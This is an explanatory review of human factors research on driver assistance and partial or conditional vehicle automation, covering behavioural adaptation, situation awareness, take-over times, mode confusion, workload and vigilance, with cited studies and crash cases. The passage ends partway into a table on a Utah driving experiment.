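# Human factors in behavioural adaptation to autonomous systems: situation awareness, alerts, workload, trust and impairment

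## What behavioural adaptation is and how driving is shared with a machine

*Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026), which draws on interviews with sixty drivers, describes an Australian driver who keeps about 10 km/h below the speed limit when controlling speed manually. When using adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows when the vehicle ahead slows, the same driver sets it to the speed limit and so travels faster. The driver considers the higher speed safe, and it may well be, but it was not an intended effect of the system, which was designed to spare people the work of holding a speed and a gap.

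Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and the systems they use work together, call such a change behavioural adaptation. The usual definition comes from an OECD expert group's 1990 report, *Behavioural Adaptations to Changes in the Road Transport System*. It covers "behaviours which may occur following the introduction of changes" to the system of road, vehicle and user, if those behaviours "were not intended by the initiators of the change" (quoted in De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, 2022).

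This definition covers changes to the road as well as the car. Pfafferott, in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design*, describes a plan to resurface slippery roads in East Germany and measure whether people then drove at different speeds. "Following" means that the behaviour comes after the change, but it sets no time limit and does not establish that the change caused the behaviour. The definition also concerns what people do, so a driver who feels more confident has not adapted until the confidence shows in speed, distance or glances. Because the behaviour must be "not intended", an observer has to know what the people who made the change intended before calling it adaptation.

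Definitions differ on whether behavioural adaptation must reduce safety. Melman (2015), in *State Of The Art Measuring and Modelling Techniques to Asses Behavioral Adaptation*, counts only changes that reduce a system's safety benefit. *The Concept of Behavioural Adaptation*, a paper on lane departure warnings, allows for positive, negative and neutral effects. Wege, Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Behavioural adaptation in response to driving assistance technologies*, also place the effects on a continuum from safer to less safe, and they question whether the OECD definition suits driver assistance. The neutral definition seems better, because studies should determine whether a change does harm, and a definition limited to harmful changes excludes the beneficial ones.

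### Who does what at each level

Most of this research uses the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale, which sorts cars from 0 to 5 by how much of the driving they do.

| Level | What the car does | What the driver must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving, though it may give warnings | All of the driving |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Everything else |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road throughout and step in unprompted |
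| 3, conditional automation | Drives itself within set conditions | Take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself within a particular environment, even if the driver does nothing | Nothing within that environment |
| 5 | Drives itself in all conditions | Nothing |

The line between Levels 2 and 3 matters most. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of research on partial automation, classes Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise as Level 2 systems. Such systems can steer and hold the car's speed for long stretches while the driver does nothing visible, but the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible. This is still true when the system allows hands off the wheel, as some do, or can begin a manoeuvre without the driver's input, as some newer ones can. The review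 warns that labels such as "Level 2+" confuse people about who is responsible.

At Level 3 the driver may look away, and the car must issue a take-over request, a signal to resume control, early enough for the driver to respond. Reading messages on a motorway is therefore part of what a Level 3 system offers, but it is an unintended and dangerous behaviour in a Level 2 car, even though the two cars can feel much the same to the driver.

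### Telling adaptation from its neighbours

Anti-lock brakes help a driver keep control of the car during hard braking. De Winter and colleagues call this kind of direct benefit from an assistance system the engineering effect. It is roughly the benefit that would remain if everyone behaved exactly as before. They distinguish it from the behavioural effect, which can offset part of that benefit. In their example, radar gave ships' crews a better view in the mid-twentieth century, and the ships then went faster through the seaways. Similarly, in a Norwegian study that Melman cites, taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead more closely than drivers without them.

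The taxi drivers seem to show risk compensation, which means taking more risk because one feels safer. The idea became politically controversial when Britain was about to make seat belts compulsory. A critic named Adams argued that belted drivers would behave more dangerously towards pedestrians and cyclists and so offset the lives saved. Parliament asked for studies to accompany the law, and Pfafferott reports that two years later they had not confirmed this prediction. The controversy led the OECD to set up its expert group, which accepted that risk compensation happens but chose the word "adaptation" because it implies no theory about the cause.

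Risk compensation is therefore one of several explanations of adaptation. Another is that drivers try to keep the task equally difficult, and speed up when it becomes easier. The cautious Australian may not have been compensating, and may have chosen the speed limit because it is a convenient number to set.

Misuse is harder to distinguish from adaptation. It means using a system beyond its intended scope, usually through overreliance, or depending on the system for more than it can do. De Winter and colleagues list misuse and adaptation as separate pitfalls, whereas Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios treat misuse as a possible result of adaptation. Melman describes drivers who hang a bottle on the steering wheel so that the car registers a hand there, and calls this cheating rather than adaptation. However, an act can be both misuse and adaptation. It is misuse if it goes beyond what the system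 is for, and adaptation if it differs from what drivers did before the system arrived. The bottle trick meets both definitions, whereas setting the cruise control to the legal limit is only adaptation.

Drivers lose skill when they become less able to do something, not when they merely choose to stop doing it. Someone who stops glancing over the shoulder because a blind-spot light warns of nearby cars has changed a habit, and may still check properly in a car without the light. Proving skill loss would require a long experiment comparing drivers who relied on automation with similar drivers who did without it, which de Winter and colleagues note is difficult to arrange. They turn instead to a 1958 laboratory study in which people practised keeping a model aeroplane level and on target. After a break of one or two years, participants performed worse at first but recovered in about fifteen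 minutes. If driving skill behaves the same way, it would return quickly, but still too late for a driver who needs it immediately.

These distinctions can be hard to apply in practice. If a driver looks away from the road on the first day with a Level 2 car, the OECD wording already counts this as adaptation, since it follows the change and nobody intended it. But the driver may be glancing at the dashboard to work out what the car is doing, and these glances may fade within a week. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), an American research charity, separates a "novelty phase" from a later "operational phase" and suggests that adaptation may begin only in the later one. It compared owners of assisted cars with people who had borrowed one for four weeks, and found a greater willingness to look away among the owners. The borrowers had also received detailed training, so time with the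 car is not the only possible reason.

A driver who starts looking away only after a month presents a clearer case. Mbelekani and Yang (2023), in *Long-term behavioural adaptation and learning curve of humans interacting with AVs*, bring together studies of how long people take to learn adaptive cruise control. In a month-long trial most drivers said they had become comfortable with it after about two weeks, or 2,800 km. In another study, with ten drives over two months, understanding and trust had levelled off by the fifth. After a month, then, the driver has probably finished learning the system, and a new habit more likely reflects a settled opinion of what the car can do. (It could still have some other cause, such as a new job with more phone calls.)

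A third driver, again one of the Australians, keeps further back from the car in front to avoid setting off the forward collision warning. For Melman, this improvement cannot be adaptation. Under the OECD definition, it depends on what the designers intended. If they meant the warning purely as a last-moment alarm, the longer gap is an unintended benefit and counts as adaptation. If they also hoped to teach people to keep their distance, the system is working as planned and the longer gap is not adaptation. The OECD group advised researchers to state the aims of a safety measure clearly before studying it. Without such a statement, they cannot classify this driver's behaviour under the OECD definition.

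### Trust and the driver's mental model

The amount of adaptation varies between groups of drivers and within one driver over time (Martens and Jenssen, 2012, *Behavioural adaptation and acceptance*). To account for this, Rudin-Brown and Noy (2002), in *Investigation of Behavioral Adaptation to Lane Departure Warnings*, proposed a model in which behaviour follows from the driver's mental model, the working picture a person has of the driving task and the system's part in it. This picture depends on feedback from the system, the driver's personality, and trust, meaning the belief that the system will do what one needs in an uncertain situation.

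Ordinary adaptive cruise control, for example, reacts to vehicles but ignores traffic lights. A driver who uses it in town will often reach a red light behind another car, and when that car stops, the driver's car stops too. Each stop raises the driver's trust. After some dozens of them, the driver may conclude that the system handles red lights, and may keep a foot away from the brake. The conclusion is false, but nothing has contradicted it because there has always been a car in front. The Department for Transport cites surveys in which drivers held this belief. *Literature Review of Behavioral Adaptations to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Sullivan, Flannagan and colleagues, 2016) makes the general point that when a system rarely reaches its limits, drivers have little chance to notice and understand them.

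Rudin-Brown and Noy tested their model in a simulator and on a test track, where drivers had to key in numbers while a system warned them if they drifted out of lane. Reliable warnings improved lane-keeping. Drivers tended to report high trust in both the accurate system and one that the experimenters had deliberately made inaccurate. Regardless of the system's accuracy, trust was more likely to grow in people who attributed events to outside forces and in people with little desire for thrills. These differences support the role the model gives to personality. The results fit the role it gives to feedback less well, since bad feedback should have lowered trust but largely did not. The model is also qualitative and does not give the strength of each influence, so it cannot predict how much faster a particular driver will go.

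Drivers adapt more to some systems than to others. The OECD group's criteria, as Pfafferott summarises them, start with whether the driver notices the measure, or at least knows about it, and can act on it. Adaptation is then more likely with immediate feedback, new freedom (to go faster, say) and a stronger feeling of safety. Abbink, arguing one side of a debate with his co-authors, holds that automatic emergency braking offers little of this. He reasons that it acts when a collision may be less than a second away, and that no driver keeps the accelerator down and leaves the stopping to the car. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, however, think that drivers who know the car will brake for them may be less cautious well before any emergency.

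### What each kind of study can show

The British review, by the National Centre for Social Research, gives a fair picture of the evidence on Level 2. It started from 6,210 papers and kept 59, all with data from 2017 or later. Thirty of these observed real driving, 21 used simulators and eight were surveys, which can record what drivers believe and admit to but not what they do.

In a simulator, researchers can make the automation fail at the same moment for every participant, which would be irresponsible on a motorway. Simulators are therefore the best tool for isolating a cause or timing a reaction. But because no one can get hurt in a simulator, people may take risks there that they would avoid on a road. Most of the simulator studies in the review had between 20 and 80 participants, many with little or no experience of Level 2, so they provide much more evidence about early use than about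 long-term use.

In field trials, people drive real cars on real roads under conditions that researchers arrange, for anywhere from an hour to several weeks. The danger is real, but a researcher often sits in the passenger seat, and participants are usually told when to switch the system on. In the stronger designs, researchers measure the same drivers before and after the change and compare them with a control group, as the OECD group recommended.

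Naturalistic driving studies give drivers no instructions. Cameras and sensors record their ordinary driving over long periods, so these studies come closest to showing what drivers do when left to themselves. Only five of the 30 real-driving studies were naturalistic. Drivers in these studies choose when to use the automation, which makes its effects hard to isolate. If they prefer to use it on quiet motorways, the difference between driving with and without it will partly reflect the difference between quiet motorways and other driving conditions.

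Crash investigators can reconstruct a single failure in great detail, including the alerts that the driver ignored in the preceding minutes. American investigators did this for one of the first fatal crashes of a partially automated car, which they attributed to overreliance on the automation. But they cannot tell from one crash how many other drivers behaved the same way that day without crashing.

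Two gaps in the research affect the findings that follow. Many studies covered only a single drive or a short exposure, so they could not show habits forming, and the Department for Transport calls longer studies essential. The studies also did not report whether their samples were large enough to detect the effects being tested, so a finding of "no difference" may only mean that there were too few drivers.

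With that caution, researchers think the five changes affect one another roughly as follows. Drivers come to trust a car that performs well day after day, so they check less. With less checking and less to do, they have spare attention, which they soon give to a phone, and they then lose track of the traffic. Alerts could interrupt this sequence, but drivers who are sure of the car, or annoyed by false alarms, may ignore them or turn them off. Impairment can also prompt drivers to use the system. They sometimes switch it on because they are tired, as several of the Australians admitted, and are then in a poor state to take back control.

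## Situation awareness: knowing what is happening when control comes back

A driver is travelling at 70 mph in the middle lane of a British motorway. A sign shows that the left lane closes in 800 yards. A lorry is ahead in that lane, and a faster car is coming up behind in the right lane. A driver with good situation awareness sees the sign, the lorry and the car, realises that the lorry will have to move into the middle lane, and expects it to do so within seconds. The faster car is blocking the right lane, so the driver eases off early to make room for the lorry.

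Mica Endsley, an American human factors researcher, described situation awareness in 1988 as three steps: perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) applies these steps to driving. Endsley numbers them Levels 1 to 3, but they are unrelated to the SAE levels of automation, so calling them perception, comprehension and projection helps avoid confusion.

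Each step can fail even when the earlier ones succeed. A driver may see both the sign and the lorry without connecting them, or may realise that the lorry has to move but expect it to wait. The driver's understanding also goes out of date quickly, because the lorry and the faster car keep moving.

### How supervising erodes awareness

People who supervise an automated system often struggle to take over when it fails, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) attribute it to a possible loss of skill and situation awareness. They say this loss arises because people monitor poorly, process information passively instead of actively, and get different feedback from the system.

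In the motorway scene, these could undermine each step. Perception suffers because a supervisor can look away from the road for several seconds without immediate consequence, whereas someone steering by hand has to watch it. The supervisor also gets less feedback through the hands and feet. Comprehension can suffer even if the supervisor keeps looking. A driver reads the lane-closure sign to decide what to do, but the supervisor has no decision to make and may never work out what the sign means for the lorry. Projection can suffer because the supervisor makes few predictions and rarely has to test them, while a driver who eases off expects a gap to open and sees straight away whether it does. The lorry's move may therefore surprise the supervisor.

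Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task using an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend or make decisions. They compared different levels of control for the human operator, then had the expert system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on their level of control. They concluded that the shift to passive processing was the most likely cause of the loss. The experiment tested navigation decisions rather than steering and did not measure crashes, so it supports the mechanism without showing how large the effect is on a motorway.

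If passivity is the main cause, telling people to watch more carefully will only partly help. Designers could instead leave them part of the task to do. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) explored whether sharing a task between person and computer, at intermediate levels of automation, could keep the operator involved. A Level 2 car divides the task awkwardly, because it takes over steering and speed control, the two activities that kept the driver involved, and leaves the driver to monitor.

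The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in 1983, in an essay on the "ironies" of automation. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) recounts her point that organisations install automation because it does a job more reliably or cheaply than a person, and then ask a person to check that it is working. The person also keeps whatever tasks the designer could not automate, often without adequate support. In a car, these tasks include handling the unusual situations in which a driver most needs an up-to-date picture of the road.

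Expertise may not be enough to prevent the problem. Electrek, an electric car news site, reported a crash involving Krikorian, a former head of Uber's self-driving division who had trained safety drivers in when and how to intervene. Krikorian was using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, and had both hands on the wheel before the car hit a concrete wall. One driver's account cannot establish what that driver had noticed or understood, but it does show that having hands on the wheel is weak evidence of either.

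However, a 2014 meta-analysis found that drivers' situation awareness could improve under automation when they had a reason to watch their surroundings.

### Measuring what a driver knows

The best-known test is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The researcher stops a simulation partway through and asks questions about it. In the motorway scene, the researcher might ask whether there was a vehicle on the right, whether it was gaining, and what the lorry was about to do. The simulator records the true state of the traffic, so the researcher can check the answers and score each of the three steps separately.

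The method cannot be used on a real motorway, where traffic cannot be frozen, and participants who expect questions may study the traffic more carefully than they otherwise would. The test also relies on memory, so it may miss knowledge that a driver uses but cannot report. It covers only what the researcher thought to ask about, and a driver could fail to recall a car two lanes away because it did not matter.

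Self-rating is easier because researchers can use it after a drive on a real road without interrupting anything. In the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people use numbered scales to rate how well they perceived and understood a situation and could anticipate events. But a driver who never saw a faster car does not know they missed it, and may give a high rating. An uneventful drive may also leave people feeling that they understood more than they did. Self-rating therefore measures confidence at least as much as awareness.

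Many driving studies infer situation awareness from behaviour. In a study reviewed by the Department for Transport, Vogelpohl and colleagues (2018) timed how long drivers took to look at the side mirrors and the speedometer after taking over from automation. Drivers who had been playing games or reading took longer than those who had had no other task. Glances are easy to record and do not depend on drivers' memory, but they are mainly evidence of perception. A driver can look in a mirror without taking in what is there, and can also know about a car from an earlier glance.

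The measures can disagree without any of them being faulty, because each covers a different part of Endsley's definition. Studies that time how long awareness takes to return can disagree for the same reason.

### How long drivers need

At Level 3, the driver may be reading when the car issues a take-over request, and then has to work out what the traffic is doing almost from scratch. The United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping systems, an early type of Level 3 system for motorways, gives the driver at least ten seconds to take control. If the driver does not respond, the car brings itself to a safe stop.

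The Department for Transport's 2025 report gives drivers' response time as about 3 to 20 seconds. A car at 70 mph covers about 31 metres a second, so it would travel between 94 and 626 metres in that time. The range is wide partly because the underlying studies timed different things.

| What the researchers timed | Time | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Taking back control on a real road, on average | About 3 seconds | 94 metres |
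| Taking back control after an activity such as playing on a tablet | 5 to 8 seconds | 156 to 250 metres |
| Feeling secure enough to resume driving in a simulator | About 12 seconds | 376 metres |
| Watching traffic for long enough to reproduce its layout | 7 to 20 seconds | 219 to 626 metres |
| Watching traffic for long enough to judge relative speeds | 20 seconds or more | At least 626 metres |

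The three-second figure comes from Eriksson and Stanton (2017) and describes how soon drivers took control. The longest times come from Lu and colleagues (2017), who showed people videos of a three-lane road and asked them to recreate the traffic. This task is much closer to a test of awareness, but it probably requires more than a safe take-over does. A driver who knows about the lorry ahead and the car alongside can manage without knowing where every other vehicle is. So neither 3 nor 20 seconds is a good estimate of the time a driver needs.

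A Level 3 car normally keeps driving while it waits for the driver to respond, so it does not travel 626 metres with nobody in control. A driver in a Level 2 car has no such guarantee and may have to take over without any request.

A driver could take control before being ready to use it. Thorpe and colleagues (1996) showed that people can get the gist of a scene within a second, which may be enough to grab the wheel and brake. In the motorway scene, however, braking hard would be a mistake if another lorry were close behind, and the driver would need to have looked in the mirror to know. Zeeb and colleagues (2016) found that secondary tasks made no significant difference to how quickly drivers got their hands back on the wheel, but drivers who had been reading or watching videos then strayed further from the centre of the lane. Marti and colleagues (2022) found that drivers who were fully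 absorbed in reading aloud from a tablet had more collisions after an unplanned take-over than undistracted drivers.

The department examined this gap more closely in its own experiment, which the research agency Lacuna ran with University College London and Loughborough University. Ninety-seven people each completed eight trials in a driving simulator. The car drove itself for two to four minutes while they watched a film, did a puzzle, drank water or did something similar, and then prompted them to take over. In one scenario the car was doing 68 mph and approaching roadworks, so the driver needed to slow down. In the other it was doing 37 mph in congestion that had just cleared, so the driver needed to speed up. A driver who changed speed appropriately had presumably understood the reason for the prompt.

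Some participants took more than ten seconds to take over. Others were quick but had not really stopped what they were doing, and those using a phone often carried on with it as they began to drive. A study that recorded only the take-over time would have counted these as some of the best results. Eye-tracking showed that participants rarely checked their mirrors after the request and looked mostly at the road and the speedometer. The researchers suggest that people did not know where to find the information they needed, and that the car could display the reason for its request. (Such displays might have a further effect, since there is evidence that better awareness can raise trust.)

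The results undermine the use of take-over time alone as a measure of safety, but they do not show that ten seconds is too short. The researchers had not told participants about the limit. They allowed 30 seconds and asked people to take over as soon as they felt "ready and safe". The two sites also defined taking over differently. Participants in London used the wheel or pedals, while those in Loughborough said they were ready and a researcher handed them control.

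### Knowing what the car is doing

Mode awareness means knowing whether the automation is on and which parts of the driving task it is doing. A driver can understand the traffic and still lack mode awareness. Suppose the driver in the motorway scene has seen the lorry, knows it will pull out, and expects adaptive cruise control to slow the car. But a light touch on the brake a minute earlier switched the cruise control off.

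Mode errors are hard to notice because the car may behave as expected for a while. If a system stops steering on a straight road but still holds the speed, the driver may not notice until the first bend. Pilots had similar trouble with cockpit automation long before cars could steer themselves, a problem Sarter and Woods discussed in their 1995 paper "How in the world did we ever get into that mode?"

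A crash in July 2026 may be an example. Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, was driving home through Palo Alto in a Tesla Model S when his phone slipped out of reach. According to Electrek's *49ers' Shanahan crashed his Tesla on Autopilot reaching for his phone*, he looked away for about two seconds, and the car drifted into oncoming traffic at roughly 20 mph and hit an SUV. A car travels about 18 metres in two seconds at that speed. Shanahan suffered a concussion and several broken bones, and the other driver was not seriously injured.

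At a press conference in August, Kyle Shanahan said he had been driving on Autopilot before his crash and did not know "whether it malfunctioned or whether I knocked it off" while turning round (NBC Sports, *Kyle Shanahan says his Tesla was on autopilot before accident*, 2026). Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* reported that he had wrongly assumed the system was on. That would make the crash a clear case of mode confusion, but it is a stronger claim than Shanahan made.

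These two possibilities imply different failures. If Shanahan accidentally turned Autopilot off while reaching for the phone, the driver's belief about the mode was correct when the phone fell but became false during the reach. If Autopilot was still on and steered badly, Shanahan knew the mode but misjudged what the system could be relied on to do. Only the car's data could settle the question. In either case, Shanahan was not watching the road and could not have seen the SUV in time, so ordinary situation awareness had also failed.

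Designers need to show drivers whether the car is steering, because drivers cannot tell this from a better view of the road. The UN regulation on lane-keeping systems requires a dedicated visual signal, placed within the driver's peripheral vision, to show that the system is active. This signal would help a driver glancing down at a phone in their lap, but a driver reaching behind the seat would need a sound or vibration when the mode changed.

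### Does "lost awareness" explain anything?

Some researchers doubt that the concept explains crashes at all. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argue that their field relies on "folk models", commonsense ideas that only sound scientific. They object that these models replace one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into things that researchers can measure, that no observation could prove them false, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to describe.

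Dekker and Hollnagel's main example was complacency, but their criticism also applies to situation awareness. Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015) summarise it as a charge of circularity in *Situation awareness*, an editorial introducing a debate on the subject. For example, an investigator might say that a driver hit a barrier because of lost situation awareness, when the only evidence that awareness was lost is that the driver hit the barrier.

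Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, adds that the judgement depends on hindsight. After a crash, anyone can find something the driver should have noticed. Loss of awareness then amounts to "the difference between what you knew then versus what I know now". Dekker worries mainly that this difference becomes grounds for blame. He describes a criminal case in which the prosecution argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and had therefore negligently caused an accident that killed two people. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend the criticism to human factors as a whole. They say the field treats people as unreliable machine parts, even though systems work only because people adapt to what designers failed to foresee.

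Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) reply that situation awareness, workload and trust rest on a large body of experiments. Researchers can measure awareness through behaviour, physiological signals and people's own ratings, and can support these measures with computer models. They also argue that awareness is distinct from performance and that claims about it can be falsified. Endsley, in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), maintains that critics have misunderstood her model. In the debate that Carsten and Vanderhaegen introduce, she also denies that the concept implies blaming the operator, and says it helps identify what designers should improve.

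Dekker and Hollnagel's objection that situation awareness is a circular explanation is much stronger against crash reports than against experiments, largely because experiments can measure awareness separately from the failure. Researchers can freeze a simulation, question the drivers, and then make the automation fail. If the drivers with the worst answers are also the slowest to respond, awareness has predicted response time. The explanation is not circular, because that prediction could have been wrong. After a real crash there are usually no such answers, so "the driver lost situation awareness" may add nothing to "the driver did not brake". An investigator would do better to state what the driver looked at, for how long, and what the car was displaying at the time.

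Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2015), in *Broken components versus broken systems*, take a third position, that systems rather than individual people lose awareness. On this view, investigators should ask how information moved between the driver, the car and the road. If Shanahan did knock Autopilot off, they would ask what the car did to signal the change as well as why the driver looked away. This keeps the concept useful for design but makes it harder to test, because researchers cannot pause a simulation and question a whole system.

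### Adaptation or a direct effect of the design?

Lost awareness can result from an adaptation but is not one itself, because adaptation concerns what people do. For example, if a Level 2 driver gradually stops checking the mirrors, that change is the adaptation, and any loss of awareness that follows is a consequence of it.

A Level 3 driver who is reading when the take-over request comes has lost track of the traffic by using the car as intended, so the loss is a direct effect of the design. Designers are responsible for giving the driver enough time to work out what the traffic is doing.

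The hardest case is a Level 2 driver who watches the road as instructed but, with nothing to decide, stops predicting what the traffic will do next. The driver's visible behaviour hardly changes, apart from the steering and speed control that the car was meant to take over. If Endsley and Kiris are right about passive processing, the design also directly causes the driver to stop predicting. An attention reminder would not prevent this, because the driver is already looking at the road.

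A direct effect of automation should appear on the first drive, so timing can help distinguish it from adaptation. The 97 people in the British experiment had only a few minutes of automation at a time, so their difficulties are weak evidence about long-term adaptation. Shanahan had used Autopilot for nine years and felt comfortable with it, which makes adaptation plausible. But Shanahan also described taking both eyes fully off the road as something "I normally wouldn't do", which suggests a single lapse rather than a habit.

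## Workload: how having less to do affects attention

People who supervise automation often notice less and respond later, even though a driver who no longer has to steer or control the speed should have more attention left for the road. Most explanations of this involve workload, the share of a person's mental and physical capacity that a task uses.

*Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load* (Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee, 2019) describes workload as the ratio of a task's demands to the resources a person has available. On an empty motorway at night the demands are low, but the driver's resources may be low too, and a driver who notices they are getting drowsy will spend effort fighting it. Workload can therefore be high when a task is very easy as well as when it is very hard.

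### Three ways to measure workload

The simplest way to measure workload is to ask people about it. On the NASA Task Load Index, the usual questionnaire, people rate a drive for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Researchers combine the ratings into one score, often from 0 to 100. Physical demand counts towards the total, so the score can fall just because the driver's arms and feet are resting. People may also misjudge how hard they were working.

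In the detection response task, the driver feels a vibration or hears a tone every three to five seconds and presses a button as quickly as possible. Drivers respond more slowly when driving leaves them less spare mental capacity. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) found in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* that people took an average of 354 milliseconds to respond in a parked car and 450 milliseconds while driving.

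However, a bored or drowsy driver may also be slow to respond. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, mention a 2018 study in which researchers took worse performance on a detection task as a sign of lower workload under automation, although it is usually taken as a sign of higher workload.

Workload can be measured from bodily signs without giving the driver an extra task or asking questions. During mental effort, the heart tends to beat faster and more regularly, and the skin conducts electricity better. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up brain rhythms that change with effort and with how closely someone is looking at a scene. But the heart also responds to movement, breathing and speech, so heart rate may be lower under automation only because the driver has stopped turning the wheel.

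### How much automation lightens the load

*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) pooled 37 studies with 1,049 participants. A system counted as highly automated if it controlled both steering and speed. On a scale from 0 to 100, drivers rated their workload at 43.5 when driving manually, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control and 22.7 with high automation. Ratings were lower with high automation in all fifteen studies that compared it with manual driving.

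Twelve of the studies gave drivers a task on an in-car display and let them work at their own pace. Drivers using adaptive cruise control completed 12% more of these tasks than manual drivers, whereas drivers of highly automated cars completed 161% more. De Winter and colleagues attribute the difference to steering. Drivers using adaptive cruise control still have to steer, so they must look at the road and make a correction at least every three seconds or so.

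Performance on tasks that didn't require looking, such as mental arithmetic or a guessing game, did not differ significantly between automated and manual driving. There were few such studies, but they suggest that automation gives drivers more time to look elsewhere without giving them much more capacity to think. Heart rate fell in most of the studies that measured it. De Winter and colleagues call that evidence frail, because many participants drove manually first and heart rate drops anyway as people get used to an experiment.

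Automation made drivers more or less aware of their surroundings depending on what they did with the time it freed. In a real military convoy, twelve drivers told to look out for barrels, cones and similar objects spotted 47% of them when the vehicle drove itself and 39% when they drove. In a simulator, six people given visual tasks such as reading a map noticed 63% of the sheep and police cars that appeared at the roadside under automation, against 77% when driving manually. Both samples are tiny, but the other studies showed the same contrast.

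These results are a poor guide to today's Level 2 cars. Almost all the studies used simulators, the average session lasted an hour, and the "highly automated" group included both systems that drivers had to supervise and systems they did not. When Stapel and colleagues singled out six conditions in which drivers had to supervise the system, self-rated workload was 13.5 points lower than in manual driving, rather than about 21.

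Vasta and Biondi looked only at Level 2 automation, using 41 studies (19 on real roads) with 1,482 participants. They found no significant overall difference in workload between manual and partially automated driving, but drivers using the automation were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things. Some studies found higher workload under automation and others found lower workload, and the result often depended on the measure and on how long people drove.

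### Why an easy task might harm attention

One explanation, proposed by Young and Stanton in *Attention and automation*, is that a person's attentional capacity shrinks to fit an undemanding task. They call this malleable attentional resources theory. A driver whose workload halved would not have half their attention to spare, because their total capacity would have shrunk too. If something then went wrong, demand would rise again and the driver could not meet it. If the theory is right, the harm should appear soon after the task becomes easy, even in drivers who aren't tired, and should be worst where the task is easiest.

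A second explanation is based on vigilance, which is sustained attention to rare events over a long period. People watching for something that seldom happens miss it more often as time passes, a pattern known as the vigilance decrement. On this view, monitoring takes continuous effort and offers little reward, so people should perform well at first, get steadily worse and report that the work was hard.

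*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) tested this prediction in a simulator. The car drove itself for 40 minutes while participants watched for hazards that the automation might not detect. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and their reactions slowed. Afterwards they rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful. In a follow-up published in 2019, participants' ability to react to hazards the car had missed fell by as much as 21% over 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019).

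The 2018 experiment had no manual drive for comparison, so it cannot show how much worse these people did than if they had been driving themselves. In a later experiment by the same researchers, which Vasta and Biondi include, 26 participants gave monitoring and manual driving about the same overall workload score, although the manual drivers reported more physical demand. This supports the idea that watching a car drive takes real effort. Hazards were probably more frequent in the 2018 study than on an ordinary motorway, where a driver might go weeks without needing to correct the car, so its 30% figure should not be applied to real roads.

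The third explanation is passive fatigue, which comes from monotony and having too little to do. In *The Influence of Driver Fatigue on Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Kreuzmair, Gold and Meyer distinguish it from active fatigue, the exhaustion that follows a high workload. Automation may relieve active fatigue but cause passive fatigue. A driver with passive fatigue should feel underworked and sleepy, not stressed, and perform worst on quiet, featureless roads.

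Kreuzmair and colleagues put 22 people through a simulated night drive at Level 3 with no other task. The drive started at six in the morning, and the participants had slept 4.3 hours on average. An observer triggered a take-over request each time a driver reached a new stage of sleepiness. In the harder scenario, which required a lane change, drivers took an average of 2.97 seconds to act when alert, 1.75 when tired and about 3.2 when they were starting to fall asleep.

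The improvement in the middle probably came from practice, since the take-overs by tired drivers came later in the session. Only six take-overs happened at the sleepiest stage. The drivers had arrived short of sleep, so the experiment does not show how much of their sleepiness came from monotony.

The vigilance and passive fatigue accounts both predict that attention worsens with time, and several studies in Vasta and Biondi's collection fit this prediction. In a 60-minute simulator experiment with 48 people, reactions under Level 2 were no slower overall than in manual driving, but they became slower after 40 minutes. On real roads, 71 drivers also showed no overall difference, but their reactions slowed more quickly over the drive when the automation was on. In another simulator study, the automated group was quicker in the first ten minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the theory of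 shrinking capacity, at least if capacity shrinks quickly.

The two accounts differ on how the driver should feel, and the evidence is split. Greenlee's participants found monitoring hard. But in a simulator study by Saxby and colleagues, people who drove with automation for 50 minutes rated their workload about the same as those who did so for 10, while manual drivers' ratings rose with time. The results may differ because Greenlee's participants had to search for hazards throughout, while Saxby's had much less to do. The same Level 2 system could therefore produce strain in a driver who follows the instructions and drowsiness in one who leaves the driving to the car.

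### When supervising takes more attention than driving

An experiment by Strayer and colleagues at the University of Utah, funded by the AAA Foundation, produced a result that underload does not predict. They recruited 30 people who had never used Level 2 automation and assigned each to one of five cars from 2017 or 2018, including two Teslas with Autopilot and a Cadillac with Super Cruise. Each person drove on two motorways near Salt Lake City, one straight and busy and the other winding through mountains, with and without the automation. A device on the forearm vibrated every few seconds for the detection response task, and electrodes recorded brain activity. Participants then commuted in the car for six to eight weeks and repeated the test.

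| Road and session | Manual driving | Partial automation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
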